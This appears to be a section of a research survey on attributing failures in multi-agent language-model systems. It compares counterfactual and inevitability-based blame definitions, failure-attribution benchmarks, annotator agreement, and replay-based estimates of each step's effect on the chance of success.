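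Both definitions require agents to act one at a time. To apply them to the coding team, suppose that R and H vote one after the other, that neither vote depends on the other, and that a run succeeds if it ends without harm. C writes a risky change and both reviewers approve it.

| Approval rule | Order of votes | Agent at the earliest inevitable step | Agent with the decisive error |
|---|---|---|---|
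| Rule 1 (both must approve) | R, then H | H | C |
| Rule 1 (both must approve) | H, then R | R | C |
| Rule 2 (either approval suffices) | R, then H | R | C |
| Rule 2 (either approval suffices) | H, then R | H | C |

The two definitions never identify the same agent. Correcting C's change would always have prevented the harm, and C acted first, so C's error is always the decisive one. But the harm never becomes inevitable when C acts, because the reviewers could still block the change. It becomes inevitable with the second approval under Rule 1 and with the first under Rule 2. If the reviewers voted simultaneously, which of them is blamed depends on the order in which the logging software listed their votes.

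In STIT terms, the agent that acted at the earliest step where failure became inevitable saw to the failure at that moment. This is a weak basis for blame, because seeing to the failure at that moment is only the last of Shi's three conditions for seeing to an outcome over time.

Naming one agent also misses cases of joint responsibility. Suppose an outside contributor wrote the risky change, so the log starts with the review. Under Rule 2, correcting both votes would have prevented the harm but correcting either one alone would not, so there is no decisive error.

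When no single correction reverses a failure, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) picks the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This works if each error makes the result somewhat worse. In this case, no single correction reduces the harm, so the reviewers tie at zero. The earliest inevitable step exists, but it identifies only whoever voted first.

Taken literally, each definition also tends to select a step near one end of the log. A language model can output almost any text, so most failures remain avoidable until very late, and the earliest step at which failure is inevitable would usually be one of the last. But for two of the three systems in TraceElephant, the annotators placed most failures in the early steps, so they seem to have meant something closer to "after this, the team was unlikely to recover".

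The decisive error, by contrast, tends to shift toward the start of the run. If the first agent could have written the complete answer in its first message, replacing that message with the answer would have made almost any failed run succeed. Liao and colleagues therefore consider only minimal repairs, which requires someone to judge what counts as minimal.

### Work that allows several faulty agents

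Some recent benchmarks do not assume that a failure has a single culprit. Yeonjun In, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had three experts mark every step of 289 logs as failure-inducing or not. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps all three experts' answers and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them. When the researchers sampled several answers from each model, the models did much better on MP-Bench than results on Who&When would suggest. They attribute the earlier poor results largely to requiring one correct label.

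Aegis-Bench has more than 9,000 runs, each of which may contain several faulty agents and several kinds of error. Jiang and colleagues score methods on it with F1, which combines the share of flagged agents that are faulty with the share of faulty agents that are flagged. Their model scores 86% at finding faulty agents but only 32% at matching each agent with its kind of error.

A list of faulty agents is still ambiguous. The label "R and H" on a log could mean that correcting either vote would have been enough, as under Rule 1, or that both would have had to be corrected, as under Rule 2. An engineer needs to know which, because under Rule 2 retraining only one reviewer would not fix the problem.

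### Where the labels come from

Most labels come from people who read the log. TraceElephant's three annotators first worked independently. Their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. In MP-Bench, experts disagreed about the failure-inducing step in up to about 60% of cases, sometimes because they expected different strategies. For example, one expert might think the team should have searched the web first, while another would accept writing code straight away.

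People seem to agree more easily on which steps are wrong than on which step decided the outcome. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a dataset in which annotators labelled 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect and agreed 89% of the time.

Annotators usually apply the counterfactual definition in their heads. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had to identify the earliest step that directly caused the failure, without running anything to check. They first saw suggestions from three language models, which may bias the labels towards the answers such models give.

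Researchers can avoid these judgments by changing a run and seeing what happens. *AgenTracer* (2026), the source of TracerTraj, replays failed runs with changes and also injects faults. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run exactly up to some point, injects an error, and lets the run continue. It contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps only the injections that turned a success into a failure.

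This gives a much better reason to believe that the labelled step caused the failure, but it also restricts which failures the benchmark can contain. Each original run succeeded, so it had no second error that would have caused the failure by itself. A single injection therefore cannot produce cases like the two approvals under Rule 2, and a method could score perfectly without being tested on one.

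### Replaying a random policy

Because of random sampling, the same agent may succeed on one replay and fail on the next. Suppose a team succeeds 60% of the time from a certain step. If someone rewords that step harmlessly and replays the rest once, the run will fail 40% of the time, and the rewording will seem to have caused the failure. A single successful replay after a correction is equally weak evidence that the original step was at fault. The answer to the counterfactual question "would the run have succeeded?" is a probability, so a yes-or-no verdict also requires a threshold.

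Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate this probability directly in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They write $V(h_t)$ for the chance that an agent succeeds if it continues from the history $h_t$ with its remaining budget of steps. They restored many intermediate states from each of 47 failed runs of a coding agent and let the agent continue from them, about 331 times per run. The drop $V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$ measures how much step $t$ lowered the agent's chance of success.

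They then asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to name the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the steps the models named, the chance of success did not drop, and only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. The two newest models also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A human annotator did this much less often, but the chance of success did not drop at five of the ten human-labeled steps that they tested.

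The biggest drop usually came early, when the agent read something and adopted a wrong diagnosis, while the models tended to label the later point where the diagnosis became visible. Restarting the agent at a point chosen from the measured values raised the expected success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, whereas restarting at a model's label lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

Sample size limits how precisely anyone can locate a drop. With $K$ replays, the standard error of the estimate is

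$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{K}}$$

If the true chance is 50%, the standard error of the estimate is about 18 percentage points with 8 replays and 9 with 32. Reliably detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take nearly 400 replays on each side of the step. Even the full procedure used by Shen and colleagues recovered the exact step of the largest drop in only 28% of simulated repetitions. In 30 of the 47 runs, the loss was spread over several steps, so no single step was clearly responsible.

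They consider the *point of no return* more reliable. This is the earliest step from which they can show, with 95% confidence at each point tested, that the chance of success stays at or below 15%. If 8 replays produced no successes, the chance of success could still be as high as about 25%, so they use 24 replays, which lower this limit to about 10%.

The point of no return resembles the earliest inevitable step, but it depends on the agent's actual policy. At that point, the whole team may still have a strategy that would succeed, even though it would almost never follow that strategy under its current policy. The decision to restart a run should depend on the policy, but whether a better reviewer could still have saved the run also depends on whether such a strategy existed.

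### Shares of the drop

In a failed run, the drops add up to the initial chance of success, so Shen and colleagues divide each drop by that total to get a share of responsibility for each step. They study single agents, but the same calculation works for a team. Suppose C writes a risky change 10% of the time, R misses 20% of risky changes, H misses 50%, and their errors are independent. If C writes a risky change and both reviewers approve it, the shares are:

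| Approval rule | Order of votes | C | R | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 (both must approve) | R, then H | 9% | 40% | 51% |
| Rule 1 (both must approve) | H, then R | 9% | 81% | 10% |
| Rule 2 (either approval suffices) | R, then H | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Rule 2 (either approval suffices) | H, then R | 57% | 0% | 43% |

These shares give more information than a single name, and they reflect the approval rule. C's share is small under Rule 1 because the reviewers would normally have caught the change. But the reviewers' shares depend on who voted first, which is reasonable only if the first approval ships the change at once. If the system counts the votes together, H's share should not be zero just because the log lists R first. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value does, would give each reviewer 21% under Rule 2, and R 61% and H 30% under Rule 1.

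The shares are also the same whether a step was unlucky or careless, because they don't depend on whether the agent knew how to avoid increasing the risk. Gladyshev and colleagues' definition of responsibility for increasing a risk does depend on this.

### Is the replay faithful?

A replay tests the original run only if it starts from the same state. Shen and colleagues could reconstruct 74% of the runs they tried and dropped the rest, so their results cover only runs repeatable enough to reconstruct.

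Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that a restored state can behave consistently and still not reproduce the original run. They saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, and restored each one five times. The five copies always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of them when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference.

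The differences never changed the final result in this experiment, but it involved no language model, so nobody knows how much they would matter with one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp still recommend that researchers measure how well a restored run matches the original before interpreting it. They found no replay method that reports such a measurement. Exact replay may not be possible with models that run on a provider's servers, in which case researchers have to compare success rates over many replays.

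They also distinguish changing what an agent sees from changing the world. Suppose an investigator edits C's message in the log to describe a safe change but leaves the risky code in place. The replay then tests how the reviewers react to the message, and harm may still follow if they approve. To test whether C's change caused the harm, the investigator has to restore the code as well.

Some replays stop too early to test the outcome of the task. Chen and colleagues steer the suspected step away from its error, then check only the next three steps to see whether the problem recurs. They keep the replay short because longer replays add noise and because a correction may not be enough for a badly designed system to succeed. Their method can support the claim that a step was faulty, but it does not establish that correcting the step would have prevented the failure.

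### What the logics and the logs could add to each other

The logics could give the benchmarks better labels. A label could list the minimal groups of agents whose corrections would have prevented the failure, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed, instead of naming one agent. The coding team's three steps can be corrected in seven combinations, so testing each combination 32 times would take 224 replays, fewer than Shen and colleagues used for one run.

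A log of 50 steps has 1,225 pairs of steps, which is too many to replay. A formal model of the workflow could shorten the list. Under Rule 2, a checker can show without any replays that if both reviewers would otherwise approve a risky change, a single block doesn't stop it, so only the two blocks together are worth testing.

Replays cannot fully replace the model, because they show only how the other agents usually respond. A guarantee of prevention must also hold when those agents behave in ways too rare to appear in a few hundred replays. A company that wants to know whether H had a real veto should therefore check the approval rule itself.

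Logs can supply facts that modellers otherwise have to guess. Replays give estimates of how often each agent misses a flaw. Records of inputs, such as those in TraceElephant, show which situations an agent could tell apart. If H saw only a summary that reads the same for a safe change and a risky one, the model should allow H only uniform strategies. A modeller who had only the outputs would see that H approved a risky change and could easily conclude that H had seen the risk.
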